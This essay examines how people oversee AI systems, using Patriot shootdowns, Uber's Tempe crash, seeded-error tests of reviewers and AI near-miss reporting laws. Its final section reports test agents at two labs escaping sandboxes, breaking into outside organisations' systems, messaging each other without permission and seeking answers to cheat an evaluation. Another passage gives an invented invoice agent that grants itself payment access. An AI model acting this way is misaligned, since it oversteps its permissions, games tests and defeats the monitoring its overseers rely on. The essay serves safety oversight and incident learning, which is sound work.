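Small losses can add up too. If an update can pass its test while being half a percentage point less accurate than the previous version, five passing updates can reduce accuracy from 99% to 96.5%. Errors then rise from 100 to 350 in every 10,000 cases. The remedy is to compare each version with the original standard, as with the greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines. This is easier with AI than with people, because engineers can archive the original version and run it on today's cases.

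The effort gradient in Rasmussen's model has no direct counterpart in an AI component, which does not get tired or want to finish early. The gradient still affects the people who maintain and supervise the component. Training can also reward a model for shortcuts that score well without doing the job properly.

### Assumptions about people and machines

The precept on supervisory assumptions carries over almost unchanged. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mainly detects and corrects them or governs how people use the system. They warn that a "human in the loop", someone who has to approve a machine's decisions, may provide only the appearance of supervision. To control the system, that person needs to understand each decision and have time to refuse it.

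CNAS describes the Tornado shootdown as the failure of three independent safeguards: target identification, the check for friendly aircraft, and the operator. But the operator accepted the machine's classification, and so was hardly independent of target identification. The same problem arises when a second checker looks only at the first checker's signature.

Manheim and Homewood propose a standard form for documenting each method of supervision. For the operator's approval of a Patriot shot, it might have read like this:

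| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Operator approves each shot |
| Timing and type | During operation, human control |
| Risk addressed | Shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft |
| Person's role | Compare the system's classification with other information |
| Conditions | A second source of information and enough time to use it |
| Ways it can fail | Operator approves out of habit, or the second source fails too |
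| Review | After any change of software, operating mode or crew training |

The conditions can stop being true when someone finds a new use for the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, a safeguard that disappears if the car carries only children. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) likewise warns that wrong assumptions about how people and AI interact often lead to breakdowns.

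Developers' assumptions about users need the same treatment. In 1991 a Patriot system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The system's software lost precision when it ran for long periods without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for that long.

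Supervisors also cannot count on an AI component to signal doubt as a colleague might. In 1983 a Soviet computer reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more, and correctly reported a malfunction. Designers can have an AI system display its confidence, but they have to test whether that confidence falls in unfamiliar situations. Otherwise, supervisors may take the absence of a warning as reassurance, as the master of the *Herald* did. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report published by Britain's nuclear regulator, lists "misattribution of cognition and intelligence" among the challenges of AI assurance. Calling an AI system a teammate may encourage that mistake.

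### Monitoring one system in many copies

AI makes some kinds of monitoring much easier. An organisation can log every decision and replay the same case as often as it likes. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 cases. A computer that handles ten cases a second could work through them in under nine hours, while a crew handling 20 a day would need 41 years.

Test results are only as reliable as the test cases behind them. Government auditors found that the Navy had tested Aegis in conditions that let crews predict the direction, timing and type of the next threat. An AI component may likewise do well on familiar test cases and then fail on unusual ones. Some large language models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary work.

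Organisations also have to check that they are measuring the right thing. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A monitor that compared the model's predictions with actual costs could have shown excellent results despite this error.

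Supervisors can still step in by exception with AI, as managers did on the carriers, if they understand the system and have time to act. Manheim and Homewood point out that some automated processes, such as fuel injection in a car, are too fast for anyone to supervise as they happen, so engineers have to set limits in advance. They also doubt that people can usefully watch a language model change complex code in real time, although people can test the code afterwards.

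Identical copies of an AI system can all make the same mistake at once, which is much less likely with human crews. If each of 60 crews independently has a 1% chance of misjudging a particular situation, the chance that ten or more do so at once is about one in two billion. If the software has a 1% chance of misjudging that situation, there is a 1% chance that all 60 copies will misjudge it when they face it. The difference is usually smaller in practice, because crews share training and copies receive different data, but a serious error in one copy is still a reason to suspect the same fault in all of them.

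An organisation therefore needs to be able to stop every copy quickly and carry on without them. CNAS credits Patriot's operators with halting the system before its errors could spread. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. That prevented further mistakes but left the batteries unable to respond in time to most ballistic missiles, though none came.

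### Near-misses without a witness

After a near-miss involving AI, investigators should still ask which barriers failed and which remained. They can often answer this better than they could for a human crew, because they can replay the event and change one input at a time. They can also search the logs of other copies of the system for similar cases. Once they find a remedy that works, they can send it to every copy in an update, whereas each human crew would have to learn the lesson for itself.

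However, the system may not recognise a near-miss. Patriot could not even detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft. People therefore have to define what counts as a near-miss and arrange for other sensors or observers to detect it.

Just culture does not apply to the AI component, which has no career or life at stake, so neither promising not to punish it nor blaming it will make it report more or act more carefully. The people around it still need fair treatment. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley thought the reprimand was unjustified because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

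A company that supplies an AI system also has a reputation to protect, and Manheim and Homewood warn that firms have reasons to hide failures or avoid looking for them. The organisation using the system should therefore secure its own access to the logs before signing the contract.

Better records would not have been enough for Patriot, because its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many training exercises and nobody had properly fixed it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that it "remains puzzled" as to why.

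## Checking that people supervising an AI system still catch its errors

Supervision can drift like any other work. Someone who studies every output of an AI system in the first month may only glance at them by the sixth, especially if the system has hardly ever been wrong. Checking an automated system less than the job requires is called automation complacency. Patriot crews who trusted their system without question are one example. An organisation can easily miss the change because careful and careless approvals look the same in the log.

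### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also faults Uber's supervision of its operators.

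The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her previous positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second, which gave the operator a chance to take over, and not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe.

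That left the operator as the last safeguard. According to the investigators, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and up with about one second left. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward the phone, including 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road.

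Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet had made the recording simpler, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use it. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, so when they began working alone, the company probably also lost its best source of information about their behaviour.

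Every test car had a camera pointing at the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even these few reviews caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash. That operator had received a reward for good overall performance a few months before the crash.

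A random check would have taken very little time. If an operator looks down for a third of each trip, a supervisor who checks ten random moments of video has a 98% chance of seeing the operator look down at least once. The supervisor would need to see this more than once, because some glances at the tablet were part of the job.

Training could not replace these checks. Uber's trainees practised on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies, but they knew to expect obstacles there. The operator in Tempe had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode. Good reactions in training are weak evidence of how closely someone will watch the road after many uneventful trips.

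The crash is better evidence of poor monitoring than of how attention normally fades. Watching a television show is an extreme and deliberate breach of the rules, and some people might do it in any job that left them alone with a phone. But Uber had relied on operators to pay attention without regularly checking that they did. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime and alert a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

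### Why rarer errors can mean less checking

Research on aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring has found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail. Making an AI system more reliable can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

Suppose an AI system examines photographs of pipe welds and passes or fails each one, and a reviewer sees 500 of its verdicts a week.

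| AI error rate | AI errors per week | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 40% | 0.6 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 0% | 1.0 |

If the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, managers might expect the errors that reach the plant to fall from 1 a week to 0.2. But if the reviewer's detection rate also halves, from 80% to 40%, 0.6 a week will reach it. The plant is still safer than before, but it receives three times as many errors as managers expect.

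A decline in detection matters more when the reviewer starts out very good. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors lets through only 0.25 a week at the AI's original error rate. After the same improvement in the AI, more errors will get through than before if the reviewer's detection rate falls below 75%, and the pipe will be less safe even though the AI is more accurate.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School identify a related problem with incentives. Careful checking takes effort, and when errors are rare, a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to secure consistent checking therefore rises sharply as the AI improves.

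Suppose, for example, that careful checking takes the weld reviewer effort worth $1 per verdict and catches 80% of errors. The employer can see only whether each verdict eventually proves right, so it offers a bonus for each correct one. At an error rate of 1%, checking raises the chance of a correct verdict by 0.8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $125 to make checking worth the effort. At an error rate of 0.2%, the bonus must be at least $625, and the employer pays it on almost every verdict, whether or not the reviewer checked.

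Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation might rationally delay adopting a better AI system, use it unsupervised and accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They see more promise in systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because reviewers then know where to concentrate. A system for checking photographs of welds would be easier to supervise if it often failed on photographs with glare and almost never on others than if it made only a few errors but could make them on any photograph.

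Many people check carefully for reasons other than a bonus, such as professional pride or fear of hurting someone, so the incentive problem may be less severe in practice. Extra pay may also do little for attention, since even a well-paid operator can find it hard to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens.

### How people supervise AI agents as they gain experience

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "calibration debt" to mean a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much independent evidence would justify relying on it. Satisfactory experiences increase reliance, while serious failures may be too rare to correct it. The article is a perspective piece and its graph of the gap is schematic, so it does not show how quickly the gap grows or how common it is.

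The evidence on how reliance changes is better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running software. Users must approve each action by default, but can choose to have every action approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

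Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This makes sense, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

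Neither reading shows whether experienced users catch more errors. Only 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Others happened because the agent was slow or the user wanted to do the next step personally. If the same share applies to experienced users, they step in to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Those interruptions could catch every serious mistake if the agent makes one in 3% of turns, but less than a third of them if it makes one in 10%.

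The comparison also mixes different people and tasks. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start and may give the agent harder work. Some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people changing a default setting they found inconvenient. The data come from one company's product between late 2025 and early 2026, and mostly concern software, which people can test before using it. A doctor or an engineer supervising AI may have no equally quick way to check the result.

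People were also less involved in more complex work. On Anthropic's wider service for software developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. An AI model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Approving each of several hundred steps is hard, and a person who tries may soon approve them by reflex.

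Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run with few interruptions, but the advice is sensible as long as someone tests whether the interventions work. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been right to step in less, but we can't tell from the number of interventions alone whether their trust was justified or they had become complacent.

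### Detection without the AI

Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to recognise an error. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who had begun using software that points out possible growths during a bowel examination, and measured how they performed when the software was off.

The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

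| Period | Examinations without AI | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the patients in both periods were alike, doctors working without AI would have missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that higher detection rates reduce the risk of later bowel cancer and death.

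The groups of patients being compared may have differed. The odds of finding an adenoma were about 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, so a small change in who was examined could matter. The link with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues allowed for age and sex. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that other differences between patients, seasonal variation or an existing trend could still explain the result. In comments published in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

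The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill, and later evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Polish result therefore gives hospitals good reason to measure unaided performance, but it is a weak basis for assuming that such performance will decline.

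Measuring how well doctors find adenomas without AI takes a long time if a hospital relies on ordinary patients. A hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors in Poland averaged only 76 each across both periods. A hospital could learn more about an individual doctor by testing them on recorded examinations in which experts have already located the adenomas.

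### Testing supervisors with known errors

An organisation can check supervision in the same way, by planting errors, called seeded errors, among an AI system's outputs and counting how many the supervisor finds. Airport security services have long done something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real bags. The test has to resemble the supervisor's ordinary work, and it should begin with a clear statement of what the supervisor is there to do.

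**State what the supervisor must detect, and how fast.** In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between taking over from a failing AI system and spotting an error in its output. Error detection works only if the error is visible and the supervisor can recognise it and has an effective way to intervene. For the weld reviewer, the statement might be: "Find any cracked weld that the AI has passed, before the pipe returns to service." For the operator in Tempe, it could have been: "Notice a pedestrian outside a crosswalk and brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend." That was the time available, according to the investigators' braking tests.

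Some supervisors have to work out what caused an error as well as notice it. Adelard expects that nuclear operators may need to diagnose an AI system's faults from their symptoms as they emerge. A test for that job should check whether people can identify the likely cause and the right response as well as spot the error.

**One way to check reviewers is to seed errors into their ordinary work.** At the weld plant, someone who does not review verdicts could label photographs of welds as passed by the AI when other tests have shown the welds to be cracked. The software would mix five of these a week into the reviewer's queue, at random times and in the usual format. It would block anyone from acting on them and tell the reviewer afterwards which cases were tests. Some should copy mistakes the AI has made, because people inventing errors may not think of the ways it fails. If a mistake could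 hurt someone immediately, as in a moving car, the test should take place in a simulator.

**The test should measure detection, time and overrides together.** A reviewer could catch every seeded error by rejecting every verdict, so the test also has to count how often the reviewer overrules the AI when it is right. The invented results below show why one measure is not enough.

| Reviewer | Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | Correct verdicts overruled | Typical time per photograph |
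|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2% | 90 seconds |
| B | 40 | 20% | 90 seconds |
| C | 22 | 1% | 15 seconds |

A and B catch the same number of errors, but B also sends about 100 sound welds a week for repair. C rarely disagrees with the AI and catches fewer than half of the errors. C's short time per photograph suggests that C has stopped looking closely. Time is a useful early warning because the organisation can record it for every verdict, and it may fall before there are enough seeded errors to show a problem. A shorter time alone is weak evidence, since practice also makes people faster.

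The organisation should decide in advance the minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch, based on the harm it is prepared to accept. If the AI makes one error a week and the plant can tolerate an average of 0.3 a week getting through, the reviewer has to catch at least 70% of errors.

Fifty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 40, the estimate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 250 seeded errors. Managers can still use 50 to detect a large decline. If they act when a reviewer misses 16 or more, there is only a 3% chance that they will act on a reviewer who still catches 80%. They have a 90% chance of detecting a decline to 60%, but only a 43% chance of detecting a decline to 70%.

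A reviewer who receives five seeded errors a week takes ten weeks to reach 50. A team of ten reaches 50 in one week, which is enough to show a decline across the team but not to judge any one member. A cumulative-sum chart of missed errors can show a slow decline sooner than separate ten-week scores.

Managers should also decide beforehand what to do at each threshold. A moderate decline in detection might lead to retraining, shorter shifts or a smaller queue. After a severe decline, the plant could stop using the AI for its most dangerous pipes until detection recovers. If detection declines across most of the team at once, the cause is more likely to be the workload, the display or the AI than any individual.

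**The plant should repeat the test after every model update.** Suppose the old weld system missed hairline cracks and the new one misses cracks hidden by glare. A reviewer who finds 80% of the old kind may find only 40% of the new kind, and a test that uses the old photographs will not show the drop. Before the update, engineers can run both versions on archived photographs and turn the new version's mistakes into seeded errors. The plant can then limit the new version to low-risk pipes until it has the first 50 results.

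Some seeded errors of the original kinds should stay in the test as a fixed baseline, so that a gradual decline shows up.

Tests of people who supervise AI agents should also include seeded errors that pair a wrong action with a convincing explanation. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a supervisor may read it for signs of trouble. But Kasneci and Kasneci cite evidence that people often accept incorrect AI recommendations, and that explanations do not reliably help them judge when to trust the system.

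### Revising the assumptions behind the test

A seeded-error test measures supervision under the conditions of the day, so managers won't learn from it that they are about to change those conditions. Post and colleagues propose a process for recognising such changes in advance that uses two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram. Designers or evaluators use these to work through a variety of scenarios and assess how well the design helps people anticipate what will happen and stay in control. This identifies the claims about human behaviour that the safety case depends on, and the circumstances in which they hold.

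The assessors repeat the process at set times to update the evidence, and also whenever a signal suggests that a claim may no longer be true. For example, Uber's safety depended on the claim that an operator would see a hazard and take over in time. Uber then removed the second operator, which changed the circumstances behind that claim, and the 18 phone violations were direct evidence against it. Either would have been a good reason to repeat the assessment before the next scheduled date.

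This kind of review has to cover the whole job, including staffing and workload, but that seems to be uncommon. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) examined 22 projects on the safety of AI, robots and autonomous systems. Only one, on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, had used a method for studying the wider work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed people to learn how tasks, tools, surroundings and organisation affected one another. Such a study may have been less useful for some of the other projects, which addressed narrow technical questions. But a company that tests a reviewer in a quiet room will learn little about how that person performs on an understaffed night shift.

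### The cost of seeded errors

Five seeded errors add only 1% to a queue of 500 verdicts, but someone has to prepare them. If each takes 20 minutes to prepare, 50 will take about 17 hours. A small organisation may struggle to find that time, or to find someone with enough expertise who isn't also a reviewer.

The plant could instead inspect a random sample of approved welds again, more thoroughly, to see what its reviewer had missed, but this usually costs more. If the AI makes errors in 0.2% of verdicts and the reviewer catches 40% of them, only about 0.12% of the approved verdicts are wrong. Inspectors would have to check about 8,300 of them to find ten missed errors.

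Seeded errors could also ease the incentive problem, because the employer knows where they are. With five seeded errors a week, a careful reviewer would check 505 verdicts, which would take $505 worth of effort, and catch about four of the five. A bonus of about $126 for each one caught would cover that effort. The employer would pay about $505 a week, compared with more than $300,000 if it paid $625 for almost every verdict. But the bonus would also have to fall when the reviewer overruled a correct verdict, and it would give people a reason to learn to recognise the tests. It may be safer to use the results for feedback and retraining than to set pay.

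### When people recognise the test

Reviewers who recognise seeded errors as tests can score much higher than they would on real errors. Suppose a reviewer recognises 40% of the seeded errors and catches all of those, but catches only half of the rest. The reviewer will score 70% but would catch only 50% of real errors. Seeded errors are easy to recognise if they share a date format, come from the same few pipes or arrive every Monday morning.

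To check whether reviewers can recognise seeded errors, testers can occasionally ask them to guess which of the errors they caught were seeded. If they guess no better than chance, the seeded errors are probably disguised well enough. Testers should also use each seeded error only once, because reviewers tell each other about the errors they find.

Seeded errors may change how reviewers behave even when they cannot recognise any of the tests, because they now meet more errors. In the weld example, five seeded errors a week raise the number from one to six. If this keeps reviewers more alert, it improves safety as well as their scores. But the improvement may disappear once the test ends, so seeding a few errors throughout the year measures reviewers' usual performance more accurately than testing them for one week a year.

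The organisation should tell reviewers that it uses seeded errors, and why. Secret tests would probably damage reviewers' trust when they found out, and they need that trust to be willing to report their own mistakes. Airlines had to give pilots similar assurances before they let observers into the cockpit.

### When the task is too fast for a person

When a test shows that people cannot catch an error because it leaves no time for review, the organisation can slow the task down. After the crash in Tempe, Uber lowered the speed limit for its test cars from 45 to 25 miles per hour. The car had come out of a bend about 243 feet from where it hit the woman, and it covered that distance in 3.9 seconds. At 25 miles per hour, an operator would have had about 6.6 seconds.

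If the task cannot be slowed down, the immediate safeguard must be automatic. People can still supervise the system over a longer period by studying its results across many cases and changing or withdrawing it. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, to distinguish it from overruling single outputs in real time.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not give one system priority. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. With no action from the driver, its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Engineers solved both technical problems after the crash, and Uber left the Volvo system on when testing resumed.

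## Reporting and using near-misses from AI systems

To supervise an AI system across many cases, people need a record of the cases that nearly went wrong. An AI near-miss is an event in which an AI-enabled system's output or action could have caused harm but did not, because of recovery or luck. The harm must be plausible, so a spelling mistake in a draft letter does not count, however often it happens.

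Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys are failing, because it used an old test result. The doctor remembers a newer result and prescribes less. Or suppose a driverless shuttle pulls out in front of a fire engine, and a remote operator stops it with a second to spare. Or suppose an AI agent that a company uses to sort invoices gives itself access to the payment system and prepares a transfer, which a monitoring program blocks.

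Nobody is hurt in these invented examples, and each could easily be forgotten by the end of the week. A useful record has to let someone who wasn't involved work out what happened.

| What to record | Wrong dose | Shuttle | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Dosing tool, with the date of its last update | Driving software and map | Model, its standing instructions and the monitoring program |
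| Inputs | Age, weight and an 11-month-old kidney test | Sensor data for the previous 30 seconds | The task, the files it read and the permissions it held |
| What the human saw | A dose, but not the date of the test | Delayed video and no alert | Nothing until the monitor raised an alarm |
| Who or what recovered | The doctor, from memory | The operator | The monitoring program |
| What would have followed otherwise | A pharmacist's check based on the same old test, then possible bleeding | Probably a collision | A wrong payment, unless the bank stopped it |

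A log may hold the model's output without recording how it appeared on screen, so information about what the human saw is easily lost. If the dosing tool had displayed the date of the test, the doctor would not have needed to remember the newer test. Filling in the last row always requires judgement, but investigators can be more consistent if they list the safeguards that remained and estimate how reliable each was, as American nuclear regulators do when they score precursors.

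Many AI models can give different answers to the same input, so investigators should also rerun the case many times on an archived copy of the same version. If the dosing tool repeats its error in 3 of 100 runs, its true error rate on that case is probably between 0.6% and 8.5%. If it makes the error every time, other hospitals using that version probably have the same problem with similar patients.

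### Where a report would go

No single scheme collects such records. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, under an order that it amended in June 2025. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance for hospitals.

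| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 | NHTSA crash order | Hospital guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Injury from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to it, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer by a model | A crash during automated driving or within 30 seconds of it, if serious enough | Any AI-related safety event |
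| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for some lesser ones | None |
| Reader | National regulators | California's Office of Emergency Services | NHTSA, which publishes much of the data | Independent bodies such as patient safety organisations |
| Protection for reporters | EU whistleblower rules | No retaliation against staff who manage these risks; reports exempt from public-records requests | Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some business details | Confidential reports with identities removed |
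| Events without harm | No | Only the deception category | Only if there is a crash | Yes |

The European duty is weaker in practice than it appears in the table. The AI Act's *Article 73* applies from 2 August 2026, and the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for it in September 2025. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little to apply to until they take effect.

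Models of a system already on sale by those dates can stay exempt from the new rules as long as their design does not change significantly. For AI, the effect of this exemption will depend largely on whether regulators treat an update as a significant change. If they do not, a company could change how its product behaves every month and keep the exemption.

Suppose the doctor who caught the wrong dose wants to report it. Article 73 would not cover the event even after 2028, because the patient came to no harm. SB 53 would not cover it either, since one wrong dose is far from a catastrophe and the tool's maker may not be a large AI developer. NHTSA's order applies only to vehicles. Only the hospital guidance would apply, and it allows the hospital to log the event and share it confidentially but does not require it to.

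Older laws on medical devices would cover near-misses better. EU device law treats a malfunction as serious if it "might have led" to death or a serious decline in health. American manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred. If the dosing tool is legally a medical device, its maker might therefore have to report the error, provided the doctor or hospital tells the maker about it. But some software that advises doctors is not a device under American law. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance also addresses how Article 73 fits with reporting duties in other EU laws.

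The other two examples would mostly go unrecorded outside the companies involved. The shuttle did not crash, so NHTSA would not hear about the operator's rescue. If operators stepped in later with each passing month, the company's crash record would look the same until a rescue failed. The invoice agent's blocked transfer would fall outside all four schemes.

### AI agents that left their test environments

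In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The companies had been measuring how well the models could hack, using simulated targets and weaker safeguards than those on their released products.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents got out of an isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also communicated with one another without permission and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Their main aim was to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

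Several weeks earlier, in late May, an OpenAI team had seen a near-miss in which an agent used an unauthorised message channel and reached the internet when it should not have been able to. As at Reagan National Airport, the people who had seen the danger were not the ones deciding how to respond. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the near-miss was. They fixed the faults they could see and allowed testing to resume, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

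OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because the company also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. OpenAI was already using such monitoring elsewhere, but not on these tests. A simpler warning sign was that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An agent that keeps working on a seemingly impossible task may be more likely to look for a way around the rules.

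OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the access.

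Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out to reach the internet. Supervision of the models relied on their being offline, and neither company had checked this carefully enough. In the most serious case, an older model realised that it had probably reached a real company and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into this difference, since the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

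The breaches were actual harms, even though nobody was physically hurt. Other events disclosed that summer are closer to near-misses.

| Event | Known result | Near-miss or harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's late-May warning signs | Unauthorised messages and internet access | Near-miss |
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Loss of credentials and private data | Actual harm |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Access to three organisations' systems, including several hundred rows of data at one | Actual harm |
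| Faults in test environments that Anthropic found later | Models used the faults but did not compromise outside systems | Near-misses |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Unauthorised actions on the live internet, with no harm found | Near-miss on present evidence |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company found the faults in the fourth row by searching its records again. The British institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model did not escape its test environment. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another case, in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Whether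 that was a near-miss depends on what the model posted.

Both companies paused some of their work and then changed how they supervise it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. After the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof at NASA before the loss of *Columbia*, when engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

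Anthropic introduced software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the test and alerts a person. The company also asks outside evaluators to verify that the test environment is sealed before each test and that the tasks can be solved. Instructions to the model must now prohibit internet access and similar actions explicitly, as in "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the model as having no access. The prohibition still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

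These are sensible responses to the causes the companies identified. Neither company has yet shown that these responses reduce the number of escapes, and a later model might escape in a different way.

### The European Commission's response

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that, according to Commission officials, both companies had told them about the incidents before going public. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. By 1 September it had sent information requests to dozens of companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

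OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the European Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's questions to leading AI developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

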